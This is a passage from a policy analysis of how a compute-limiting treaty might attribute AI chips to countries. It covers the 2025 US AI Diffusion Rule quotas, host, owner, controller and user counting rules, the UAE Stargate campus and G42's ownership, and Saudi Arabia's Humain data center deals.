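The main drawback of double ceilings is that hosts must accept limits. European states had reason to accept them because each wanted limits on its neighbors' armies. The UAE has much less reason to fear a data center in Saudi Arabia, and accepting a limit would mean giving up investment. If a host refused, the American national ceiling would still apply, but no territorial ceiling would cover a sale to an outsider.

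Negotiators could reduce this drawback by setting generous territorial ceilings. The tank ceilings in the 1999 agreement add up to 35,574 for the national accounts and 36,217 for the territorial ones. The agreement still allowed no more than 35,574 tanks in the area, because every tank counted against both a national and a territorial ceiling. In the same way, negotiators could give several Gulf states territorial ceilings that each leave room for the same expected investment. This would not raise the worldwide limit on chips as long as the national ceilings stayed fixed.

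Double counting also makes the published figures easy to misread. If every state takes part, the national totals add up to the real stock of chips, and so do the territorial totals. Adding the two sets together counts every chip twice. A single figure for each country, covering every chip it hosts or controls, would count chips held abroad twice. If the world had 20 million chips, 5 million of them outside their controlling company's home country, those figures would add up to 25 million. The parties should therefore publish national and territorial totals in separate columns and never combine them.

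Temporary allowances for chips would need much tighter rules than those for armies in Europe. A data center might reasonably need to exceed its ceiling for a few weeks while new machines replace old ones. But withdrawing extra tanks largely removes the threat they pose, whereas a company could train a model during those weeks and keep it after the extra chips were gone. The treaty could require the company to leave the new machines switched off until it had disconnected the old ones.

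A territorial ceiling is harder to justify for chips than for tanks. In Europe it was meant to stop armies from massing near a border, but chips are no more threatening to China in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. A territorial ceiling on chips would limit how many a host government could seize, which may matter in a few countries with very large foreign data centers. Elsewhere, the parties could keep the double reporting without the territorial ceiling. The United States would report the chips its companies control in the UAE, the UAE would report the chips located there, and inspectors could look into any difference.

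## The American chip quotas of 2025 and the choice of where to build

The United States, acting alone, created the most detailed system of national chip quotas so far. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces American export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. The rule set a quota of advanced chips for most countries and specified which chips would count toward it.

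The rule was an export control. The countries with quotas had not agreed to them, and the United States set no quota for itself. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the rule's aims as stopping chips from reaching China through other countries and keeping most countries at least a generation behind the most advanced AI. The rule's drafters still had to answer questions that a treaty would raise, such as whether an American company's data center in the Gulf belongs in the host country's account.

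### Three groups of countries

The rule divided the world into three groups, which Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) lists in full.

| Group | Members | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Listed countries | The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Japan and Taiwan | No quota |
| Middle tier | All other countries, including India, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the UAE | A quota for each country |
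| Embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | BIS would normally refuse a license |

Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation. CSIS converts this to 49,901 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $1.25 billion. A country that filled its quota in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. A country could double its quota to 99,802 H100-equivalents by giving Washington security assurances, but that would still have been about 200 fewer than the Emirati data center in the opening example needs.

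BIS planned to add up the TPP it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025. Every application needed a purchase order, which made it harder for companies to reserve quota for chips they might never buy. Earlier purchases did not count, so a country that had bought 30,000 H100s in 2024 had the same allowance as one that had bought none, although the regulation described the quota as a limit on the "cumulative installed base".

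Because the quota was measured in TPP, each newer chip used up more of it. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,200 of its GB300s. CSIS describes this as a shrinking cap. The permitted computing power would have stayed the same but become a smaller share of the world's total as chips improved. A treaty with fixed ceilings in H100-equivalents would have the same effect.

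### Chips outside the quota

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. These small orders did not count toward the quota, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The regulation defined the buyer as the ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But unrelated companies each had their own allowance, so thirty of them could have brought 51,000 H100s into one country in one year, more than its quota for all three years.

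Large companies had two other routes. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country could apply for "universal" status. After security vetting, it could build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed countries without a license for each shipment, within these limits:

- at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the listed countries
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside the listed countries
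- for American companies, at most 50 percent outside the United States

An American company could thus have placed 7 percent in each of three middle-tier countries, 4 percent in a fourth, and another 25 percent in allied countries. The calculation covered chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, so transferring chips to an Irish subsidiary would not have changed the result. Chips the company rented from others did not count.

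Companies from middle-tier countries could apply for "national" status, which gave them a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved them. This allowance was to rise from about 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027, so an approved company could eventually have held more than six times the quota of the country where it operated. Applicants would have had to make verifiable security commitments, and the Emirati company G42 was a possible applicant (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

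The quotas therefore limited only purchases too large for the small-order exemption, made by companies with neither status. They did not limit the total number of chips in a country, so a treaty ceiling with the same exemptions would provide little information about how much computing power a country had.

Chips that a company lost, moved elsewhere or resold also stopped counting toward its allowance for national status. An export control can work this way because the next owner usually needs permission too. Under a treaty, a resold chip would have to be added to the buyer's total on the day it left the seller's, or companies could remove chips from the count by selling them.

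### Whether an American data center used its host's quota

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms, in its answers to companies' questions, that an American company with universal status would not have used any of its host's quota. It also gives the example of a company with neither universal nor national status, whose licensed chips would all count against the host's quota. The example does not mention the company's nationality, so an American company without universal status would presumably have used quota as well.

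The regulation is less clear about what would have happened once a country's quota was full. Under one paragraph, officials would normally approve applications from companies with American or allied parents, but under another they would refuse applications for any destination that had reached its limit. Both paragraphs seem to apply to an American company with no special status.

If the American cloud company in the opening example had held universal status, its data center would have used none of the UAE's quota, but the 7 percent limit would have required the whole corporate group to have at least 1.43 million H100-equivalents in total. Without that status, the data center would have needed twice the UAE's basic quota.

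What the rules allowed also depended on the other parties. If the cloud company had hired a contractor to run the machines, the contractor would have needed its own universal status, and an ordinary Emirati firm was not eligible for it. The French customer could have used the chips to answer its users' questions. But the data center's owner would have needed BIS's permission before anyone trained a closed model there with more than 10^26 operations, even though France was a listed country. At the training speed assumed earlier, the data center could have reached that threshold in about twelve days.

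Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* describes an approval system based on both the buyer's nationality and the data center's location. The quota followed the host rule, while universal status followed the controller rule. The user's nationality affected what some chips could be used for, but not which quota they counted against. Mixing the rules did not have to cause double counting, because BIS kept all the accounts and could assign each shipment to a category when it approved the export.

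### How the percentages favored large companies

A percentage limit lets a large company place more chips abroad than a small one. Under the 7 percent limit, a company with 2 million H100-equivalents in total could have placed 140,000 in one middle-tier country, nearly three times that country's quota, while a company with 100,000 could have placed only 7,000. Once a company reached the limit, it had to add 93 chips elsewhere for every 7 it added in that country.

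Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS expected to put it over the 7 percent limit. Oracle could in theory have got back under the limit by building much more in listed countries. The industry as a whole was further from the limits. CSIS cites estimates that the United States already had over half of the world's AI data center capacity, and that the listed countries together had more than three-quarters. The limits would therefore have changed the plans of companies with unusually large foreign projects more than those of the average company.

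### The end of the quotas

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The regulation nevertheless formally remained in place for another eighteen months. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, calls the announcement a "blanket non-enforcement policy" and concludes that the department should have submitted it to Congress.

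BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a regulation on remote access by Chinese companies. The regulation states that BIS never enforced the rule. A few of the rule's provisions survived, including an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster. The new regulation drops the rule's national quotas but keeps a headquarters test. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

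BIS never enforced the quotas, so no record exists of how companies would have rearranged their chips to stay within them. A simple model can at least show what a company would want to do under each attribution rule.

### A company that wants 30 more units

Suppose States A and B each have a treaty ceiling of 100 units, where one unit is 1,000 H100-equivalents. State A has 100 units and State B has 80. State C has not joined the treaty, so it has no ceiling. At the start, each state's companies own and use all the chips in that state.

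A cloud company with headquarters in State A has 60 of the state's 100 units and wants 30 more. The new chips would cost $750 million at about $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's figures. The table gives hypothetical costs for six ways to get around the ceiling, compared with adding the chips at home. The chips stay in State A unless the company builds elsewhere.

| Escape | Extra cost per year | Attribution rules under which it works |
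|---|---|---|
| Build in State B | $1 million per unit, for up to 20 units | Host |
| Build in State C | $2 million per unit | Host |
| Register the chips to a subsidiary in State C | $0.1 million per unit | Owner |
| Sell the chips to an independent company in State C and lease them back | $1.5 million per unit | Owner, controller |
| Move headquarters to State C | $150 million in total | Controller; also user, for chips the company uses itself |
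| Rent the chips to customers from State C | $1 million per unit | User |

Under the owner rule, the company would register all 30 units to a subsidiary in State C for $3 million a year. The same engineers would run the same machines in State A, so the ceiling would have almost no effect. This result hardly depends on the exact figures, because registering a subsidiary will nearly always be cheaper than moving a data center or finding new customers.

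Under the host rule, the company would build 20 units in State B and 10 in State C, at a cost of $40 million a year. State A's official total would stay at 100 even though its companies now had 130 units. Of the four rules, only the host rule removes chips from State A's total when they are moved abroad, so it most directly influences where companies build.

The cheapest way around the controller rule is to sell the chips and lease them back, which would cost $45 million a year. The buyer would want a profit and compensation for the risk that the chips became outdated, and it might refuse to renew the lease. If the treaty counted long leases as control, leasing the chips back would no longer work, and the company would have to consider moving its headquarters.

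Moving the headquarters would cost $150 million a year regardless of the number of chips, so it would be cheaper than leasing only if the company needed to remove more than 100 units from State A's total. But the move would remove the company's existing 60 units as well as the new ones, reducing State A's total to 40 and making room for competitors to expand. State A's government might welcome that room, even if it regretted losing the company.

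Under the user rule, the company could rent 30 units to customers from State C for $30 million a year, perhaps by offering them a discount. This would damage the treaty less than the other escapes because, although the company's business would grow, companies from State C would use the extra computing power.

The company might instead want 30 more units for its own AI models. If it currently rents 30 of its 60 units to other companies in State A, it could take those back and rent the new ones to State C's customers. State A's companies would still use 100 units. The customers that lost their chips could not replace them by renting abroad, because anything they rented would count toward State A. If companies report their customers honestly, the user rule is the only one under which the ceiling limits how much computing power State A's companies can use.

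Except for the owner rule's place, the ranking of the rules by cost of escape depends on the assumptions. If building in State C cost only $0.5 million extra per unit, the company could put all 30 units there for $15 million, making the host rule cheaper to escape than the user rule. Negotiators would need real estimates of these costs before claiming that one rule was harder to escape than another.

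### What the hosts stand to gain

Under the host rule, State B could charge for its spare quota. Each unit costs the company $1 million less in State B than in State C, so State B could ask for nearly that much per unit, or about $20 million a year for all 20. It could take payment as a tax, a share in the data center, or computing power reserved for local companies. Its own companies could not then use those 20 units, so the sale would be a bad deal if those companies expected to need the units soon.

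The price would rise if State C joined the treaty and accepted a ceiling with no spare room. Suppose each extra unit earns the company $5 million a year at home. After the $1 million extra cost of building in State B, the company could pay up to $4 million per unit for quota, or $80 million a year for 20 units. State B would therefore want State C to join, but State C would lose the advantage that had made it attractive.

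Under the controller rule, neither host could charge for quota in this way, because foreign-controlled chips would not use any of it. State B could welcome data centers even after its own companies had reached the ceiling. State C could instead attract headquarters and leasing companies. Under the owner rule, it could sell registrations, much as some countries register foreign merchant ships, though competition from other states outside the treaty would probably keep the fees low. Companies in State C would gain most under the user rule, because cloud providers from capped states would compete for their business.

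The AI Diffusion Rule would have given hosts less power to charge for quota, because BIS would have decided on the licenses. A host government could still have withheld land, electricity or building permits. It would also have had good reason to prefer companies with universal status, since that would have left its quota free for others. CSIS expected the biggest losers to be middle-tier countries with large plans to build capacity that was not for big American cloud companies.

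### When the rule outweighs power, permits and capital

Cheap power, easy construction and financial incentives already draw American and allied cloud companies to particular places, according to CSIS. Egan (2025) warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that permits and energy supply could limit construction in the United States, while some nondemocratic countries can offer energy, capital and flexible regulation.

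A counting rule changes the decision only under certain conditions. Let *d* be the extra yearly cost of running one unit abroad instead of at home, after any subsidies. Let *q* be the yearly profit the company would lose if the ceiling prevented it from adding that unit at home. Under the host rule, if the company's only alternative is to give up the unit, the ceiling sends it abroad when:

0 < *d* < *q*

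In the model, *d* is $2 million in State C and *q* is $5 million, so the company builds there because of the ceiling. If State C offered a subsidy of $3 million per unit, *d* would fall to minus $1 million and the company would build there even without a treaty. If *d* were $6 million, the company would cancel the expansion. If State A still had room under its ceiling, *q* would be zero and the counting rule would not affect the choice.

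Differences in electricity prices are probably too small to outweigh a binding ceiling. If 1,000 H100s and their cooling draw 1.4 megawatts, a saving of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour is worth about $370,000 a year, far less than the $5 million of profit at stake. Waiting for electricity costs much more. If a grid connection takes two years longer at home, the company loses $10 million in profit per unit. A shortage of power or permits could therefore lead companies to build abroad long before their home state reached its ceiling.

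Under the controller rule, a company could still build abroad to get power, but that would not give it more room under the ceiling, so it would choose sites mainly on ordinary costs. The owner rule would also have little influence on siting, because the company could change the registration and leave the chips wherever they were cheapest to run. The user rule would affect which customers a cloud company sought, and might lead it to build near those who needed fast connections.

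The host rule could affect construction even before a ceiling took effect. A data center can outlast several generations of chips, so a company choosing a site in 2027 might consider a ceiling it expected in 2029. If it thought its home state would soon reach its ceiling, it could secure land and power abroad early. It might instead rush to build at home if it expected the treaty to exempt existing data centers.

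A home government worried about losing data centers could adopt something like the American 50 percent limit. Suppose the United States had a ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents under the host rule and required all its companies to keep at least half of their chips at home. Those companies could then own at most 10 million abroad, for a total of 20 million. China would get some of the protection of a controller rule, but that protection would depend on a regulation that the US government could stop enforcing with a press release, as it did with the 50 percent limit in May 2025.

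## The UAE campus: American chips, Emirati land and a company told to become American

On May 15, 2025, two days after the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a data center campus in Abu Dhabi. It would have 5 gigawatts of capacity on 10 square miles and be the largest AI campus outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI. Its first two buildings should hold about five times as much computing power as the basic quota the rule would have given the whole country.

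### Who owns, runs and uses the campus

The Emirati side supplies the land, the buildings and most of the money. Its lead company is G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Chavez writes in *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025) that G42 reportedly funds and owns Stargate UAE, and that its data center subsidiary, Khazna, probably designed and built the physical infrastructure.

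Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a directory of large data centers, lists G42 as the "likely" owner and OpenAI as the user. G42's press release, carried by AAP as *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, describes the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI". But Washington's first export approvals under the deal covered only American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, and G42 had to argue that it could safely own advanced chips as well as house them. In November 2025, G42 won approval for 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. If each of those is a single chip, they would fill about a third of the first two buildings, and either G42 will buy the rest later or an American partner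 will own them.

OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati statement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services across the region (UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*). Chavez instead expects American companies to run the AI systems and the Emirati side to run the facilities, though the details were still open in October 2025. That would split operational control, with Emirati staff managing the doors, power and cooling, and American staff deciding which programs run.

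OpenAI's customers may be anywhere. The Commerce Department notes that nearly half of the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. Under the user rule, the computing used to answer an Emirati ministry's ChatGPT questions would still count toward the United States, because the rule treats OpenAI as the user.

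Construction has gone fairly quickly. Land clearing began in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. The first 200 megawatts were scheduled for completion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). The builders finished the two buildings a few months late, in December 2026 (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). They have yet to commission the site, and crews are mobilizing for the next phase (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

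### Half a million chips a year

Under the reported terms of the May 2025 deal, the UAE may import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year. G42 would keep a fifth of them and American companies would get the rest, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) puts G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Chavez describes the agreement as preliminary and its duration and final quantity as uncertain.

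The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 GB300 chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips (Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025)). At that rate, one year's allowance of chips would nearly fill Stargate UAE, and filling the whole campus would take about five years.

Epoch AI puts the first 200 megawatts at 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. The conversion that CSIS used for the AI Diffusion Rule implies about 3.8 per chip, or 379,000 in total. The two probably differ because TPP uses a chip's highest score across all bit lengths, and the GB300 is especially fast at very short ones. For a full year's allowance, the gap exceeds 600,000 H100-equivalents, so negotiators would need to choose a conversion before arguing about which country the chips should be attributed to.

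The examples below use Epoch AI's figure, which makes a year's allowance 1,265,000 H100-equivalents, with 253,000 going to G42 and 1,012,000 to American companies. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2.02 million H100-equivalents by early 2028. That is eight times the computing power of the first phase on five times the electricity, evidently because Epoch AI expects faster chips in the later buildings. The projected total is more than G42's whole reported share over the life of the deal, so American companies may end up owning some of the cluster's chips.

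### License-free chips, until April 6

In July 2026, BIS changed the terms. Its new regulation, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, keeps the license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts three sets of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
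- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, until April 6, 2027

The final recipient and every end user must be on the list. The regulation sets no limit on how many chips an approved buyer may receive and does not mention the 500,000. BIS also says it intends to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm that is not on the list.

License requirements here depend more on who is buying the chips than on where they go. Microsoft can bring chips into Abu Dhabi without a license, while an unlisted Emirati company in the same city needs one. The exemption for American companies' subsidiaries follows the same logic as the controller rule, as did universal status under the AI Diffusion Rule.

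G42 and Core42 can keep their place if they "become U.S. companies" by April 6. The regulation does not define the phrase, and at least four readings are possible.

The companies could register in the United States, which would require little more than setting up a Delaware holding company and exchanging shares. They could move their headquarters there, which may be the most natural reading, since BIS calls the eight American companies "U.S.-headquartered". But a headquarters can be anything from the place where executives run the business to the address listed on a form. American investors could buy more than half of the shares. Or a single American company could take control by gaining the power to appoint the directors.

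These readings can give different answers for the same company. Suppose three American investors each held 17 percent of G42 and one Emirati investor held 49 percent. Americans would own the majority, but the Emirati investor would be by far the largest shareholder and could probably still choose the management. An agreement giving the Emirati side a veto over the chief executive would make G42's nationality even harder to determine. G42 and Core42 could also have different nationalities if G42 sold Core42 to an American company and remained Emirati.

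The regulation's explanatory section and its operative text also differ slightly. The explanation says the two companies will have to apply for renewed approval if they fail to become American. Under the operative text, their approval ends automatically on April 6 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so a company that became American in March might still lose its approval if BIS did nothing. Either company could then apply for renewed approval, and the commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The regulation does not require G42 to give up chips it has already received.

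The vagueness may suit BIS, which can decide later whether a particular deal is American enough, but a treaty could not leave that decision to one party's export control agency.

### The talks on American ownership

On September 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW, the options also included a new company in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment. Its shareholders already include two American companies, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, as well as Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

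Even Amazon and Microsoft depend on a list that BIS can amend, and their only advantage over G42 is that their entries have no expiry date. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership would turn a license into a property right.

The pressure on G42 comes mainly from its past ties to China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, G42 removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to a monitoring system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using its clusters to break export rules. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* reports that some experts in Washington see the partnership as a chance to draw an uncommitted country toward the United States.

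Critics still worry that Chinese companies will get the chips or use them remotely. Chavez notes that reports of possible diversion continued even after G42 cut its Chinese ties. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Lutnick to testify about the July regulation and its national security risks (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026)). She and other Democrats also object to Emirati investments in a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. A staff report on the Senate Banking Committee website raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected that suggestion and told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its Chinese ties.

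A change of shareholders would address only part of the concern about China, because the same engineers could still run the same machines for the same customers. It would give American courts and regulators a parent company they could punish, which is a real deterrent, but the monitoring system addresses remote use more directly, if it works.

### Changing the count without moving a chip

G42's position provides a nearly real case for testing the four attribution rules. Suppose the UAE has received a full year's allowance and installed all of it on the campus. G42's Emirati subsidiaries own 253,000 H100-equivalents, of which OpenAI uses 200,000 and G42 uses 53,000 for its own models. American parent companies own and use the other 1,012,000.

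The table compares how two changes would affect the number of H100-equivalents that count toward the UAE. The rest of the 1,265,000 count toward the United States. In the first change, an American company buys 51 percent of G42 and takes control, but G42 and its subsidiaries stay registered in the UAE. In the second, G42 transfers legal title to its chips to a new subsidiary in Delaware, and the Emirati shareholders keep control.

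| Attribution rule | Before | American company takes control of G42 | G42 moves title to Delaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner rule | 253,000 | 253,000 | 0 |
| Host rule | 1,265,000 | 1,265,000 | 1,265,000 |
| Controller rule | 253,000 | 0 | 253,000 |
| User rule | 53,000 | 53,000, or 0 if G42's home state follows its new parent | 53,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that 253,000 H100-equivalents and the buildings around them cost $7.6 billion. A legal change could move all of these chips from one national account to the other while the servers stayed in place. If G42 owned every chip at Stargate UAE in 2028, a takeover could shift 2.02 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 10-million ceiling in the earlier examples.

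Unlike moving title to Delaware, a real sale of control would require G42's owners to give up part of the company and its profits. But they might not need one, because the controller rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. If they put a new American holding company above G42 and gave it a small head office in Virginia, the chips would count toward the United States while remaining under the same Emirati control. To prevent this, a treaty would need to define a headquarters by where the senior managers work or, better, look through a holding company to the people or government that control it.

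A treaty would also change what the United States wanted from G42. Today it has reason to make the company American, because American ownership gives it more influence over the chips. But if the United States were at its ceiling under the controller rule, the takeover would put it 253,000 chips over, and American companies would have to switch off the same number elsewhere. The United States might then prefer that G42 stay Emirati under American monitoring. China could object that G42 was already effectively American, since it had an American customer, monitors and supplier.

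The parties could adjust the ceilings when a company changes hands, so that the takeover would raise the American ceiling by 253,000 and lower the Emirati one by the same amount. Each country's spare room and the combined limit would stay the same. China might still refuse, because American companies could then raise the American ceiling by buying foreign firms. The parties could instead leave the ceilings alone and recognize a change of control only after it has lasted a year. That would at least stop a company from moving its chips to another country's count by selling 51 percent of its shares the day before the count and buying them back the day after.

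The host rule avoids these problems because a contract can't change where a building is. Its weakness, shown in the same table, is that the UAE's account would include 1,265,000 H100-equivalents although Emirati companies used only 53,000 of them.

### Seizure and the power supply

Supporters of the host rule can reply that the host ultimately controls a chip, whoever normally uses it. Emirati police could take over the campus, and the government could cut its electricity. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*), so the American companies could hardly replace that supply themselves. Chavez warns that without clear legal arrangements, the host's sovereignty over the buildings and equipment may override American influence.

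Contracts offer some protection. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. In October 2025, Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE. But an arbitrator could only award Microsoft money, so Emirati officials would still have the machines.

The UAE's ability to cut off the electricity is a weak reason to count the chips toward the UAE because, like a supplier's ability to disable chips remotely, it provides no computing power.

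The possibility of seizure is a better argument, because the UAE might be able to use the chips it seized. It would need people who could replace the software, reset the access controls and keep the machines running without the manufacturer's help. Many host countries would struggle with this, but the UAE is better placed because Core42 already runs AI chips in its own cloud business.

Even so, seizing the chips would usually leave the UAE worse off. In the example, it would gain the American companies' 1,012,000 H100-equivalents. G42 would receive that many in four years from its own share of the allowance, and sooner as chips improved. The UAE would also lose future shipments and risk its investments in the United States, where it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion. It would have much less to lose by seizing the chips if the United States had already stopped exports and frozen Emirati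 assets over another dispute.

A treaty could deal with seizure without applying the host rule to every chip. It could count the campus under the controller rule, but move the chips to the host's account once the controlling company had lost access for 30 days. If the transfer put the UAE over its ceiling, the UAE would have to switch off the excess chips or violate the treaty. Without a transfer clause, the two governments might disagree about whose account a seized cluster belonged in. The UAE could cite the American company's legal title, while the United States could cite Emirati control of the site.

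### Chips within range of Iranian missiles

The UAE also has to defend the campus. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters. Iran has attacked the nearby Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

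Emirati officials are now revising the plan. Four people told Reuters the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase would stay where it is, with added protection against air attack. For the rest, officials are considering underground sites, including mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The new design also includes air defenses. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

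A host country's responsibility for defending chips is a poor reason to count them toward that country. An Emirati missile battery keeps a data center running but does not give Emirati companies use of its chips. The UAE could fairly ask the American companies to share the cost of defense or to provide some computing power in return. If the UAE got 50,000 H100-equivalents for its own companies this way, the user rule would count those toward the UAE and would not change how the rest are counted.

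The Amazon outage supports the American argument that a chip abroad can be worth less than one at home, but it would be difficult to decide how large the discount should be. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens. A discount set in 2025 would probably have been too small, and one set during the war might look too large after a few years of peace.

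Spreading the campus across the UAE would not change the count under any of the four rules, although inspectors would have more sites to visit. Moving chips across a border would change the count under the host rule. If a company tried to evacuate 100,000 H100-equivalents to a neighboring state that had reached its ceiling, that state would have to turn them away or break the treaty. The parties could let a state exceed its ceiling temporarily in wartime, provided the evacuated chips stayed off until the state had room for them.

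The choice of rule would also affect where a company could replace chips destroyed in an attack. Suppose the United States and the UAE are both at their ceilings, and a missile destroys 100,000 H100-equivalents that an American company owns in Abu Dhabi. Under the controller rule, the loss makes room in the American account, so the company can install replacements in Texas. Under the host rule, the loss makes room in the Emirati account, so the company can rebuild only in the UAE unless it finds a third country with spare capacity. The UAE would probably welcome this restriction, but the company and its insurers might not.

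Under either rule, the parties would need proof of the loss before anyone installed replacements. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of wrecked machines against the register, but a fire or a collapsed building might leave few numbers legible. A company could then report 100,000 H100-equivalents destroyed when the attack had destroyed only 60,000, and run the other 40,000 elsewhere without their being counted in any country's total.

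## Saudi Arabia: data centers under another country's law

In 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a law that would let foreign governments and companies run data centers in the kingdom under foreign law. This complicates the host rule, which otherwise looks hard to manipulate because selling shares doesn't move a building. Under the proposed law, the building would stay in Saudi Arabia while much of the legal authority over it passed to another state.

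### Humain and its American partners

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. All data centers in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026.

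Humain plans to run some data centers itself, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In a separate "AI Zone" in Riyadh, Amazon Web Services (AWS) will deploy and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips, according to Saudi Gazette. Humain is also working with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on a site of more than 500 megawatts to train and run xAI's Grok models. That site would have more capacity than the whole country had in early 2026.

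The US has approved exports of far fewer chips than these plans require. AFP's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300. This would cover Humain's first 18,000 chips but less than a quarter of those planned for the AI Zone, so AWS would presumably need its own approvals. Saudi Arabia has not received the favorable export status that the UAE got in July 2026.

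Humain and its partner DataVolt have begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). In October, Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, 50 of them for an American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The user rule would count about 60 percent of that expansion toward the United States, but the companies have not named the customer, so China could not check the claim.

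Humain is also expanding into American data centers. Any chips it owns there would count toward the United States under the host rule and toward Saudi Arabia under the controller rule.

### Who owns the chips and who runs them

Chavez compared two Emirati and two Saudi deals in October 2025 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The four deals divide control in different ways:

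| Deal | Who has the building | Who runs the cloud or AI systems | Special security arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and others | General partnership between the two governments |
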